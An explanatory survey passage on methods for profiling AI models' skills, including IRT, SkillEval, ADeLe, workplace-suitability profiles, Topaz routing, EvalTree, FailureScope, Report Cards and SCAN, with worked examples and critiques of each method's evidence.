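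The predictive test is whether several factors predict a benchmark better than one overall score does. Zhu left out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other 11. A simple average of those 11 explained 77% of the differences between models, while three factors explained 81%. The improvement is small but statistically reliable, and it remained when Zhu used only one version of each model.

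The two tests give different results because a specialty can be too small to count as a factor but large enough to improve a prediction. In the original data, the second factor accounted for as much variance as 0.91 benchmarks. To pass the structural test, it needed to reach 1.57, the level that random data can reach with so few models. To pass the predictive test, the extra factors only had to reduce errors by more than chance would.

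The predictive result has weak points, however. It depends on the statistical method. Simple linear methods favored three factors, while methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall, favored the single score. Three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better, so the extra information isn't specifically about economic work. When Zhu left out one economic benchmark, the other three remained among the predictors, so leaving out all four at once would be a harder test.

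Zhu concludes that the results justify publishing the benchmarks separately. They don't show that a column called "economic" measures a distinct ability, and the same applies to "coding" and "reasoning". A coding score can help a programmer choose between two models even if most of it reflects general capability, but a high score on its own doesn't show that a model is a coding specialist.

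## Estimating a model's skills from its answers to individual questions

A single axis such as "reasoning" can cover both tasks that a model does very well and tasks that it does very badly. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) compares a small DeepSeek reasoning model's scores on four benchmarks whose creators all present them as tests of mathematical reasoning. The model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy part of OlymMATH, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH. The model's score for reasoning would depend almost entirely on which of the four benchmarks the profile used.

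A score on one benchmark can also be too coarse to show differences in specific skills. *SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models that score 63% and 65% in mathematics, although one may be better at algebra and the other at geometry. Finding such differences requires item-level answers, recorded in a table that shows whether each model got each question right.

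### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for human tests, is a standard way to analyze such a table. It predicts each answer from one number for the model and two for the item:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. *σ* is again the logistic function. Ho and colleagues' capability index uses the same formula with whole benchmarks in place of items.

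Suppose an item has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2. A model with an ability of 1.5 has a 73% chance of getting it right, and a model with an ability of 0.5 has a 27% chance. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the chances would be 56% and 44%, so the models' answers to it would be weak evidence of which model is better.

This version still gives each model only one ability. Researchers can replace *θ* with a list of abilities, but these dimensions have no names and no fixed meaning. If two dimensions matched algebra and logic, their sum and difference would predict the answers equally well. Running the same software again might therefore produce different dimensions.

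### How SkillEval builds a profile

SkillEval, which Arda and colleagues released in October 2026, avoids this problem by naming the skills first. It uses the answers of 3,811 openly available models to 9,523 items from five benchmarks: MATH, BBH (BIG-Bench Hard), GPQA, MuSR and IFEval. The procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini reads each item and lists the skills needed to solve it. Its instructions forbid general labels such as "logical reasoning" and ask for specific ones, such as factoring polynomials. This produces 13,276 different phrases, about three per item.
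2. Software converts each phrase into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and merges similar phrases until 100 skills remain.
3. A table called a Q-matrix links items to skills, with a 1 if the item needs the skill and a 0 if it doesn't. An item's phrases often end up in the same merged skill, so the average item needs only 1.5 of the 100.
4. A neural network estimates each model's mastery of each skill, from 0 to 1, by fitting the recorded answers. It predicts an item's difficulty and discrimination from the item's text, so it can also handle items that no model has answered.

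The network can't have negative weights, so a higher mastery value never lowers the predicted chance of a correct answer. Without this rule, a high value for algebra might predict worse answers to algebra questions, and nobody could read it as mastery.

A small invented example has three items and two skills. The model's mastery is 0.8 in algebra and 0.4 in keeping track of events. In place of the network, a simple rule takes mastery minus difficulty for each skill that the item needs, adds the results, multiplies by 5 and applies *σ*:

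| | Algebra | Event tracking | Difficulty | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 82% |
| Item 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 38% |
| Item 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 for each skill | 50% |

Profiling works in the other direction, inferring mastery from answers. Suppose a model gets item 1 right and items 2 and 3 wrong. Weakness in either skill could explain the failure on item 3, but the other two answers suggest that the problem is event tracking. This set of answers has a probability of 25% under the profile above, but only 3% under the reverse profile, with 0.4 in algebra and 0.8 in event tracking. A model that got only item 2 right would have the same total score but the opposite profile.

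Arda and colleagues report a similar pattern for a real item about people trading books, which needs two skills:

| Item | Models with both skills | First skill only | Second skill only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book trading (following events, following trades) | 74% | 33% | 22% | 10% |
| Writing task (word limits, adapting dialogue in Urdu) | 93% | 97% | 42% | 12% |

The book-trading item fits Zhong and colleagues' weakest-link pattern, because a model needs both skills to do well. The writing task doesn't fit it, because models with only the word-limit skill did at least as well as models with both. The writing task may not need the Urdu skill that the Q-matrix assigns to it.

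### Checking the skills and the predictions

To check the labels, three annotators with engineering degrees judged whether answering the item required the skill in each of 780 item-skill pairs. A majority accepted 652 pairs (83.6%). The annotators weren't asked whether any skills were missing, and they saw revised skill names instead of the automatic ones.

Some of the automatically generated skill names are poor. The "quadratic formula" skill includes a question about where √(√(*x*² − 16) − 3) is defined, which reduces to *x*² ≥ 25 and doesn't need the formula. The skills also vary greatly in size, so a profile with 100 numbers is less detailed than it looks. One skill, "truthfulness of nested statements", covers 1,880 items, a fifth of the total, while 36 of the 100 skills have fewer than ten items each.

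Arda and colleagues trained the network five times from different random starting points, and the models' mastery estimates for a given skill had an average correlation of 0.96 between runs. For IRTNet, a rival method with unnamed dimensions, the average was about 0, rising to between 0.10 and 0.43 after the researchers rotated the dimensions of one run to match the other as closely as possible. However, all five SkillEval runs used the same Q-matrix, so the result shows only that the estimates are repeatable once the skills are fixed. A different labeling model might produce different skills.

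The researchers measured predictions by AUC, the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing scores 50%. On items that the network hadn't seen, SkillEval had an AUC of 72.15% and IRTNet had 75.35%. Using named skills therefore makes the predictions somewhat less accurate, because the network can use only the skills that an item's labels allow.

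On items it had already seen, SkillEval scored 81.73%, while ordinary IRT, with only one ability per model, scored 86.16%. IRT estimates each item's difficulty and discrimination directly from the answers, whereas SkillEval infers them from the item's text. In this test, having better information about the items helped more than having 99 extra abilities per model. However, ordinary IRT can't make predictions for new items, because it has no estimate of their difficulty.

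SkillEval was better than IRTNet at comparing models. Its predicted scores on new MATH items had a correlation of 0.977 with the models' real scores, compared with 0.852 for IRTNet. On IFEval, the correlations were 0.966 for SkillEval and 0.718 for IRTNet.

### What a skill score adds to overall accuracy

A strong model will have high mastery of most skills, so mastery could simply be overall accuracy under 100 different names. Arda and colleagues tested this with partial correlations. A partial correlation measures how closely two quantities move together after removing whatever a third quantity can predict. For each of 41 skills, they compared the models' mastery with their accuracy on new items that need the skill, after removing what older scores could predict. Squaring a correlation gives the rough share of the remaining differences that mastery explains:

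| Scores already known for each model | Partial correlation | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.35 | 12% |
| Accuracy on each of the five benchmarks | 0.135 | 2% |
| Accuracy on each of 38 subtasks | 0.021 | Less than 0.1% |

When the researchers shuffled the skill labels of new items within each benchmark, the average fell only from 0.35 to 0.22. Much of the information that mastery adds beyond overall accuracy is therefore about which benchmarks a model is good at. The same shuffle reduced the 0.135 to about zero, so the skills do contain a little information beyond the five benchmark scores.

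But the 38 subtask scores already contain almost all of this information from SkillEval's profile. A subtask is a group of similar items that a benchmark's creators put together, such as puzzles about who is lying, and its score is the average over a model's answers to those items. The skills may be more useful for a benchmark that has no subtasks.

#### Choosing a model for each question

Arda and colleagues also used the profiles for routing, which means choosing a model for each question. Choosing the model that SkillEval rated most likely to succeed on each question gave correct answers to 65.7% of 1,905 new questions, compared with 63.1% for routing with IRTNet and 61.6% for the strongest single model.

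A second version chose the model that needed the least computation among those whose predicted chance of success was above a threshold. With a threshold of 80%, it reached 99.9% of the strongest model's accuracy using 25% of the computation. With a threshold of 95%, it was 3.7 points more accurate than the strongest model and used 37% of the computation.

A profile with one score per benchmark, rather than 100 skills, would probably have been enough for much of the gain in accuracy. The strongest model overall got only 37.5% of the MATH items right, while the model that ordinary IRT ranked first got 53.0% and also did better on GPQA. Using that model for those two benchmarks and the strongest model for the other three would have raised accuracy to 64.1%, achieving about three-fifths of SkillEval's gain, although this choice benefits from hindsight.

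The researchers also point out that on 723 of the items, at least one small model succeeded where the strongest model failed. That is nearly all of the roughly 732 items the strongest model failed. With so many models, a few will guess correctly on almost any multiple-choice question, so the figure is weak evidence that small models have hidden specialties.

#### Profiling a new model with a few questions

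SkillEval can also profile a new model without testing it on every question. An adaptive test picks each question based on the model's earlier answers, favoring questions that need several skills and that the model has about a 50% chance of solving. After 20 questions, the predicted benchmark scores were off by an average of 6.1 points, the same as after 100 random questions. With no questions, the error was 9.5 points.

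Estimating the skill profile itself takes many more answers. After 20 adaptive questions, the mastery estimates had an average correlation of only 0.42 with estimates from all 7,618 available items, rising to 0.66 after 500 questions. A short test is therefore enough to estimate benchmark scores roughly, but not to identify strengths and weaknesses in detail.

The profiles also transferred badly to new benchmarks. Arda and colleagues trained the network on MATH, BBH and GPQA and tested it on MuSR and IFEval, where its AUC was 46.9%, slightly worse than guessing. Routing on IFEval was right 41.0% of the time, compared with 43.7% for a random choice of model. Some of IFEval's skills had no training items, but this doesn't fully explain the failure, because most IFEval items needed only skills that the training items covered.

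### ADeLe: rating how much an item demands

ADeLe replaces SkillEval's yes-or-no labels with ratings. Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics, each with levels from 0 to 5+. Eleven cover general abilities, such as verbal comprehension, verbal expression and logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual an item is and how long it would take a competent person. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.

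Five people rated a sample of the items and then reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86, where 0.7 is usually considered good.

The ratings help explain the four "reasoning" scores. A typical GSM8K item requires level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in logic, well below the DeepSeek model's abilities of 4.5 and 4.3. The hard OlymMATH items require about level 4, and sometimes level 5. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easy OlymMATH items but much more scientific knowledge. This is why the model did slightly worse on GPQA, and why a low GPQA score is poor evidence of weak reasoning.

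#### From ratings to an ability score

To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers group items by their level on that scale and leave out any item that has a higher level on another scale. They then plot the share of correct answers at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve reaches 50%.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same study, uses the natural-science curve of Llama 3.1 405B as an example. The model got 62% of the relevant items right, and its ability was 4.3. If the test repeated its 699 level-5 items 500 times, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would stay the same.

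An ADeLe score also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, unlike IRT estimates and the interactions in a profile table. The ADeLe Team gives this as a reason to define abilities in advance rather than discover them by factor analysis. Factor analysis can't find an ability that every model has to the same degree, because that ability causes no differences between models.

Ability estimates above 5 are less certain. No item is rated higher than 5+, so these estimates depend on the shape of the curve, which the researchers force toward zero at level 20. The profiles are also weak on coding and writing, because they have no coding scale and few items demand much verbal expression, the scale closest to writing.

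#### Predicting answers on new tasks

For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program to predict success from an item's 18 ratings and the chance of guessing its answer. They compared it with a language model that they had trained to predict success from the item's text. The table gives averages that count stronger models more heavily. Calibration error is the typical gap between the predicted chance of success and the actual success rate:

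| Items to predict | AUC, demand ratings | AUC, text | Calibration error, demand ratings | Calibration error, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 84% | 84% | 1.1 points | 4.3 points |
| New tasks | 81% | 79% | 2.2 points | 7.5 points |
| New benchmarks | 75% | 69% | 3.7 points | 12.1 points |

On new tasks, the ratings give only a slightly higher AUC but much better calibration, which matters to anyone who wants to reject jobs with, for example, less than a 90% chance of success. Training the program took 4 seconds per model, compared with 300 hours for the language model, though GPT-4o first had to rate all the items. On new benchmarks, predictions were less accurate for reasoning models. The AUC was 71% for OpenAI's o1, compared with 83% for GPT-4o.

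These results support the demand ratings more than the ability profiles, because the program's input is the ratings, not the 18 ability scores. The preprint also reports that six of the dimensions predict almost as well as all 19, and that much of the predictive power comes from an item's length, unusualness and guessability. Good predictions therefore don't show that the 18 scales measure 18 separate abilities.

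The models are also old. The best of them, o1, got 84% of the items right, and the ADeLe Team acknowledges that much stronger models have appeared since. Today's leading models would need harder items, because a model's ability can't be estimated well from a curve that never falls to 50%.

### Profiles for workplace tasks

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) use the rating method to assess which AI systems suit which kinds of work. They started with 18 abilities of their own, such as planning, working memory and understanding emotions, and had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rate 19,535 items from 22 benchmarks. They dropped two abilities because the two models' ratings differed too much, and merged the other 16 into eight dimensions because many of them tended to occur in the same items.

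The eight dimensions are language, general knowledge, memory for events, social understanding, planning, instrumental reasoning, keeping track of objects, and combining and controlling information. Writing and coding have no dimension of their own.

For each dimension that an item demands, the method subtracts the demand level from the system's capability to get a margin, *m*. It then combines the margins for the item's *K* dimensions with a formula that gives extra weight to the lowest one:

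$$z = \alpha - \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} e^{-m_k}\right)$$

The chance of success is *σ*(*z*), and *α* is a constant that all systems share. Suppose *α* is zero and a system is 2 levels above an item's language demand but 1 level below its planning demand. A plain average of the margins would give 0.5, or a 62% chance of success. The formula gives −0.36, or 41%, because strong language skills only partly make up for weak planning. The researchers chose this degree of compensation because it worked well in simulations, so they assumed a weakest-link effect rather than testing for one.

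To find out what jobs require, the researchers surveyed employees and kept 410 responses. Each person chose the five most important activities in their job, such as problem solving or building rapport, and divided 100 points among the abilities each activity needs most. A system's suitability for an activity is an average of its capabilities, weighted by these points.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most suitable of six systems for all 18 activities, and Gemini 3 Flash was second. Employees said that most activities need the same core of knowledge, language, memory and planning, so the weights hardly differed between activities. An overall ranking would have been enough to choose the best system. The order changed mainly among the other four systems, with GPT-4o mini, for example, moving up for building rapport.

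All six systems had similar profiles, strongest in knowledge, language and social understanding and weakest in keeping track of objects. But the study doesn't assume that level 4 in one ability is as demanding as level 4 in another, so the apparent weakness with objects could partly come from a stricter rubric. Average capability was 5.6 in general knowledge and 0.3 in keeping track of objects, while the systems' accuracy on items that needed each ability was much closer, at 59% and 46%.

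Unlike SkillEval and ADeLe, the workplace method has no published test against real results on new tasks. Prunty and colleagues simulated 20 systems with known capabilities and recovered their profiles with an average correlation of 0.84. But they used the same formula to create and analyze the simulated answers, so this shows only that the method works if the formula is right. They describe the suitability scores as comparisons for deciding what to try first, not as probabilities of success.

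| | SkillEval | ADeLe | Workplace study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label for each item | Yes or no for 100 skills | Levels on 18 scales | Levels on 8 dimensions |
| Models tested | 3,811 | 15 | 6 |
| AUC on new items from familiar benchmarks | 72% | 84% | Not tested |
| AUC on new benchmarks | 47% | 75% | Not tested |

The AUC figures for SkillEval and ADeLe come from different models and items, so the gap between them isn't a fair measure of which is better. ADeLe's 20 benchmarks also range from very easy to very hard, which makes successes easier to tell from failures. Still, ADeLe stayed well above guessing on new benchmarks, while SkillEval did not. One likely reason is that any new text item has a demand level on each of ADeLe's scales, whereas a named skill is useful only if the training data include enough items that need it.

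### When a model takes another route

SkillEval, ADeLe and the workplace study all label an item from its content, not from how a model solves it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes an ADeLe demand profile as what a "fully competent solver" needs to answer correctly. But a model may solve the item differently. For example, GPT-5.2 passed a faulty SWE-bench item by remembering a setting from the software's release notes, which would have counted as debugging in a skill profile.

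Prunty and colleagues raise the same problem with coding. Human programmers rely on planning and practiced procedures, whereas a language model may succeed by matching patterns from its training data. If so, even accurate descriptions by employees of their own work could be a poor guide to what an AI system needs to do the same work.

ADeLe's scale for how unusual a question is partly addresses memorization, since a model is less likely to have memorized an uncommon question. However, GPT-4o estimates how common each question is without seeing the tested model's training data.

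Using a language model to label items for other language models also seems circular. Prunty and colleagues reply that the labeling model only applies rubrics that people wrote, which is a different task from solving the items. This reply is reasonable for ADeLe and the workplace study, but it doesn't apply to SkillEval, where GPT-4o-mini creates the labels itself.

Those labels also depend on what the labeling model is given. Arda and colleagues had the model label 2,470 math and science items again, with and without a worked solution. The overlap between the two sets of labels was 0.37, compared with 0.73 between two runs without the solution. A second language model rated neither set better overall. Human annotators can reject an irrelevant skill, but they too judge which skills a person would need.

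A skill score can predict well even if the skill is mislabeled. If a model recalls the answers to one family of puzzles, its high "logic" score will correctly predict success on similar puzzles. The wrong label matters when someone uses the score to predict performance on an unfamiliar logic problem or to decide what training the model needs.

A researcher could test a label more directly by changing a logic puzzle's names, setting and wording while keeping its structure, so that a memorized answer no longer helps. If the model's success rate stayed the same, the logic label would be more believable.

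## How tables of strengths and weaknesses are written from results

Many readers see a model's profile as a description, such as "strong at coding, weak at long documents", rather than as scores. Whoever writes the description has to decide what to compare each score with and how large a difference counts as a strength or weakness, and either choice can change the description.

### Strong compared with what?

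Here are three more invented models:

| | Coding | Long documents | Writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 70 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Model E | 85 | 55 | 70 | 70 |
| Model F | 88 | 60 | 92 | 80 |

A writer can compare a score with the model's own average, with the other models, or with a fixed standard. Suppose a company needs at least 65 in coding and 75 on long documents. Two of the scores then get these verdicts:

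| Score | Model's own average | Average of the other two models | Company's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| D's 70 in coding | Strength (+10) | Weakness (−16.5) | Good enough (+5) |
| F's 60 on long documents | Weakness (−20) | Strength (+7.5) | Not good enough (−15) |

All six verdicts are correct, but they are useful to different people. A developer deciding what to fix in model F may care most about how its scores compare with the model's own average. A buyer who has to choose one of the three models needs the comparison with the other two, and a buyer who could also hire a person needs the comparison with the fixed standard.

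The model's own average is the easiest comparison to misuse, because it doesn't account for how hard each test is. All three models score better in coding than on long documents. D's interaction in coding, which adjusts for its overall level and the difficulty of the category, is −1, so its apparent strength there comes entirely from the coding test being easy.

### Splitting each benchmark across skills

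Topaz, a program that chooses a language model for each step of a larger job, produces a table of eight skills from ten public benchmarks. Okamoto, Erol and Riedl (2026), in *Explainable Model Routing for Agentic Workflows*, describe how it does this:

1. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reads a description of each benchmark, with sample items if available, and divides a total weight of 1 among the skills. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gets 0.40 for logic, 0.30 for code and 0.30 for tool use.
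2. Topaz divides each model's score on a benchmark by the best score among the five models in the comparison.
3. A model's skill score is the average of these shares, using the weights from step 1.

$$\text{skill score} = \frac{\sum (\text{share of best score} \times \text{weight})}{\sum \text{weight}}$$

The table below shows the full calculation for the OpenAI GPT-5.2 row. The paper gives the weights and the final skill scores, and the shares in the second column follow from those. Two pairs of benchmarks have identical weights, so each pair appears as one line with its average share and combined weights.

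| Benchmark | Share of best score | Math | Logic | Code | Tool use | Facts | Writing | Instructions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextArena | 0.957 | | 0.15 | | | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.35 | |
| SearchArena | 0.995 | | | | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | | 0.30 |
| BFCL v4 | 0.722 | | 0.15 | | 0.70 | | | 0.15 | |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.000 | | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | | | | |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.987 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | | | | 0.10 | |
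| GPQA | 1.000 | 0.20 | 0.45 | | | 0.35 | | | |
| MMMU and MMLU-Pro | 0.973 | 0.60 | 0.60 | | | 0.80 | | | |
| MATH-500 and AIME | 0.998 | 1.40 | 0.60 | | | | | | |
| **Skill score** | | **0.991** | **0.974** | **0.992** | **0.849** | **0.981** | **0.971** | **0.903** | **0.995** |

GPT-5.2's score for tool use is (0.30 × 0.995 + 0.70 × 0.722 + 0.30 × 1.000) ÷ 1.30, or 0.849. This is its lowest score, and it is low because of one test, BFCL, which checks whether a model can call software functions correctly. BFCL also lowers the score for following instructions, so one poor result looks like two weaknesses. The score for following instructions would be 0.973 if GPT-5.2 had matched the best model on BFCL.

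The summaries column depends on SearchArena alone, where people vote on answers that draw on web searches. A model could score 0.995 there without being particularly good at summarizing a document.

The two Arena tests also make weak models look better than they are. Their scores are ratings, which have no natural zero, so dividing a model's rating by the best model's doesn't give a meaningful share. Mistral Small 3.1 gets 0.872 for writing and 0.506 for math, which makes writing look like its strength. But its TextArena rating works out at about 1338, or about 0.90 of the best model's 1481, and under Arena's formula it would win only about 30% of battles against that model. On SearchArena, Mistral and Llama 4 Maverick both have a share of 0.817, which corresponds to a rating of 1000. This may be a default value, since it is round and the same for both models.

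Topaz then has Gemini 3 Flash explain its choices. In a case study of a customer support system, Topaz picked Claude Opus 4.5 for technical diagnosis when cost didn't matter, and Gemini 3 Flash attributed the choice to Claude's superior logical reasoning and tool use. But Claude's logic score is 0.966, below Gemini 3 Pro's 0.988 and GPT-5.2's 0.974. Claude beat Gemini 3 Pro by 0.711 to 0.709 on the overall match with the task, and only because of tool use. Okamoto and colleagues argue that the explanations reflect the real decision because Gemini 3 Flash writes them from the recorded numbers, but this example shows that a model can have the right numbers and still describe them wrongly.

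They report no test of the skill weights or the profiles, and they leave to future work whether Topaz's choices lead to better results in practice.

### Searching for the branch where a model fails

Topaz fixes its eight skills in advance. Other methods divide the results into smaller groups and look for ones where a model does unusually well or badly.

In 2024, Arena used decision trees to identify models' strengths and weaknesses from their results. Each tree starts with a model's win rate in all its battles, then splits the battles by category, such as math or creative writing, and shows the win rate in each branch. A branch can also combine categories, which is how Arena found that Yi-Lightning was weak at following instructions except in creative tasks.

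The branches soon contain few battles. Suppose a model wins 50% of 2,000 battles, 44% of the 300 that test instruction following, and 56% of the 40 among those that are also creative. The 95% margin is about 6 points for the group of 300 and 15 points for the group of 40. The weakness in instruction following is therefore fairly believable, but the better result on creative prompts could easily be chance. Arena reports no test of the trees.

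Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, build a tree from the items themselves:

1. As in SkillEval, a language model describes the ability that each item needs, and software turns the descriptions into numbers.
2. A clustering program splits the items into groups with similar descriptions, then splits those groups again until each branch ends in one item.
3. A language model names each group by summarizing the groups below it.

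On the MATH benchmark, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the items about counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% of those about geometric relationships that use trigonometry.

To find weaknesses, EvalTree compares a model's accuracy on each group of items with a threshold that the user picks. The accuracy must be far enough below the threshold that chance is an unlikely explanation, because results on small groups vary a lot. Suppose the threshold is 60% and a model solves 17 of 40 items (42.5%). A model with a true accuracy of 60% would do that badly only about 2% of the time, so the group counts as weak. If the model solved 4 of 10 items, its accuracy would be lower (40%), but the group wouldn't count, because a 60% model would do that badly about 17% of the time.

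A second rule stops the labels from being too broad. EvalTree reports a group only if all of its larger subgroups are weak too. If a model is bad at abstract algebra but good at basic arithmetic, EvalTree moves down the tree to the subgroups instead of reporting "algebra".

The method doesn't correct for the number of groups it tests, so it can flag some groups in a large tree by chance. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to the user to choose a stricter threshold.

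They checked EvalTree in three ways against two earlier methods, TextDiff and QualEval:

- **New items.** The tested models scored lower on new items from the weaknesses that EvalTree found than on items from the weaknesses that the other methods found.
- **Planted weaknesses.** The researchers made up results for an imaginary model with ten known weaknesses. EvalTree recovered them more accurately than the other methods for most lengths of list.
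- **Training.** They used the weaknesses to generate extra training data for Llama 3.1 8B. Its accuracy on MATH rose 2.5 times as much as it did with data aimed at mathematical ability in general.

The training result is the most convincing because, unlike the first two checks, it doesn't depend on a language model deciding which items belong to a weakness. To find 20 weaknesses, TextDiff cost about 20 times as much as EvalTree in language-model use, and QualEval cost about 8 times as much.

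A model can rank low on a capability because of how the test measures it. When Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 ranked well below Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B, two much weaker models, on a group of prompts about inclusive and ethical communication. Many of these prompts were toxic requests. GPT-4 refused them, and voters tended to prefer the models that complied, so a table based on this ranking would have listed a strength of GPT-4 as a weakness.

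#### Grouping items by who fails them

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups test items mostly by which models fail them and gives little weight to their content. A history question and a programming task can therefore end up in the same group if the same models fail both. Saban tested 18 models on 2,664 items from six benchmarks and kept the 1,253 items that at least one of four recent models failed. A clustering program sorted these into 25 groups, and GPT-5.4 named each group based on five examples.

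The main check was to leave out one model, build the groups from the other 17, and see how well a small sample of items could rank the missing model's weaknesses. The Kendall correlation with the true ranking was 0.81 with 50 items spread across the groups, 0.64 with 50 items balanced by benchmark, and 0.34 with 50 random items. With 100 items, spreading them across the groups no longer did better than balancing by benchmark (0.74 compared with 0.76).

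The names are much less reliable than the groups. When GPT-5.4-nano checked ten items from each of 15 groups in an earlier version, it labelled only 54.7% as fitting the group's name. The share was 93.3% for arithmetic groups but 30% for the parts of the largest group. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-nano also classified the type of failure differently in 4 of the 15 groups. Each time, GPT-5.4 classified it as a failure of reasoning and GPT-5.4-nano as a lack of knowledge, so the same group could make a model look "weak at reasoning" or "weak on facts".

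The data has a bigger problem. All four recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are recorded as failing 356 of 500 items from MMLU and 453 of 500 from MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. But all four failed only 4 of 164 items in HumanEval, which also consists of short Python tasks. In a group of items about business governance, GPT-5.4 has a failure rate of 96%, while the much older Llama 3 70B has 7%. A scoring fault, such as a program that couldn't read the newer models' answers, is a more likely explanation than such a large gap in knowledge.

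These 809 items are almost two-thirds of the 1,253 that Saban grouped. The correlation of 0.81 doesn't rule out a scoring fault, because a method that predicts failures will also predict correct answers wrongly scored as failures.

### Letting a language model write the report

Language models have been used to describe other models' abilities in full sentences since at least *Report Cards* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024). In that paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read a model's answers to a small batch of questions and drafted comments on about ten aspects of a topic. It then read further batches and merged its new comments into the draft. Reading in batches produced better descriptions than reading all the answers at once, which led to vague summaries.

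According to one card, Llama 3 8B struggled with combinatorics. On a new question, the model had to count the ways to choose three cards of different suits from a standard deck. The answer is 4 × 13³, or 8,788, but the model calculated 13 × 12 × 11, or 1,716. This mistake fits the comment on the card, although the researchers picked the example.

They also ran three broader tests. In the first, another model saw two cards and two sets of answers to three questions, and had to match each card to a set of answers. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

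| Topic | With report cards | With sample answers | By overall score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school mathematics | 75% | 71% | 72% |
| High school physics | 73% | 59% | 70% |
| High school biology | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Willingness to be modified | 74% | 90% | 56% |

The last column shows results for a rule that uses no card and assigns the better set of answers to the model with the higher score in the topic. In mathematics the cards were only 3 points better than this rule, and in biology they were no better. In these subjects, therefore, the cards mostly showed which model was stronger, not how the models differed. Sample answers worked best for questions about a model's willingness to be modified, partly because models use recognizable phrases that the cards were meant to ignore.

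The second test measured faithfulness, meaning whether a card accurately describes a model's ability in the topic. A judge model compared pairs of cards and picked the better model, which produced one set of ratings. The models' actual answers produced another. Yang and colleagues calculated *R*², the share of the differences in one set of ratings that the other explains. Cards scored higher than Chatbot Arena ratings or a few sample answers. But the test doesn't check individual sentences, so a card could pass by getting the model's general level right even if every detail was wrong.

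In the third test, 18 volunteers gave 230 ratings of how clear, relevant and informative the cards were. The averages were above 4 out of 5. When language models rated the cards, their scores agreed only weakly to moderately with the volunteers'.

#### Reports from rankings

*SCAN* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write its report from rankings instead of answers. SCAN has 3,343 prompts in six domains: writing, roleplay, knowledge, coding, mathematics and reasoning. Each prompt has several tags, such as "Java" or "causal reasoning", and every tag covers at least 19 prompts. DeepSeek-R1 scored the answers of 21 models on a scale from 100 to 300.

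The judge first compares answers from three other models to identify which criteria matter for a prompt, then scores each answer on those criteria. Its scores agreed with human judgments on 69.6% of answer pairs, compared with 56.9% without the criteria.

SCAN then compares a model's rank on each tag with its overall rank, and reports a strength or weakness if the two differ by more than a set number of places. That number is five in the paper and three in the published set of reports, *Model Weakness Analysis Report* (2025).

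Under this rule, someone who compared only the lists of strengths and weaknesses would choose the model that came last over the one that came first. GPT-OSS-120B came first overall, so it can't rank higher on any tag, and its report lists 302 weaknesses and no strengths. Even fifth place out of 21 counts as a weakness. Phi-4-mini came last and has 71 strengths and no weaknesses, though a strength can be as low as 17th place.

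Small samples add to the problem. If a model's scores typically vary by 40 points from one prompt to the next (an assumed figure), an average over 19 prompts has a standard error of about 9 points. In the middle of the ranking, several models can easily score within 9 points of each other, so chance alone could move a model by a few places.

### One SCAN report checked against its data

The report on ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro is a good one to check, because Wang and colleagues also publish the model's scores in all six domains:

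| Domain | Prompts | Doubao's score | Rank out of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 1,108 | 175.36 | 18 |
| Roleplay | 470 | 173.19 | 15 |
| Knowledge | 540 | 192.40 | 14 |
| Coding | 636 | 187.05 | 12 |
| Mathematics | 344 | 192.35 | 6 |
| Reasoning | 245 | 181.46 | 13 |
| Overall | 3,343 | 182.23 | 14 |

The report, written by DeepSeek-V3.1, is correct that Doubao ranks 14th overall and that mathematics is its relative strength. But "exceptional" overstates its mathematical ability, since Doubao is 53 points behind the best model in mathematics and only 5 points away from the model in tenth place.

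The report, which DeepSeek-V3.1 generated, also lists reasoning as a significant weakness of Doubao. This generalizes from a few narrow tags, including causal reasoning, on which Doubao ranks 18th. In reasoning as a whole, it ranks 13th, one place above its overall position.

The list of weaknesses omits writing, although Doubao ranks 18th there, four places below its overall rank. Every weakness on the list shows the same four-place drop. The writing result is also much better supported, since it is based on 1,108 prompts.

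According to the report, Doubao's overall score is below the median because it is weak in reasoning, roleplay and coding. Readers can check this because the overall score is the average over all prompts. Matching the median model in reasoning would raise Doubao's overall score by 1.6 points, while matching it in writing would raise the score by 7.5. The median is 21 points higher, so both improvements together wouldn't close the gap, but writing accounts for far more of it than reasoning does.

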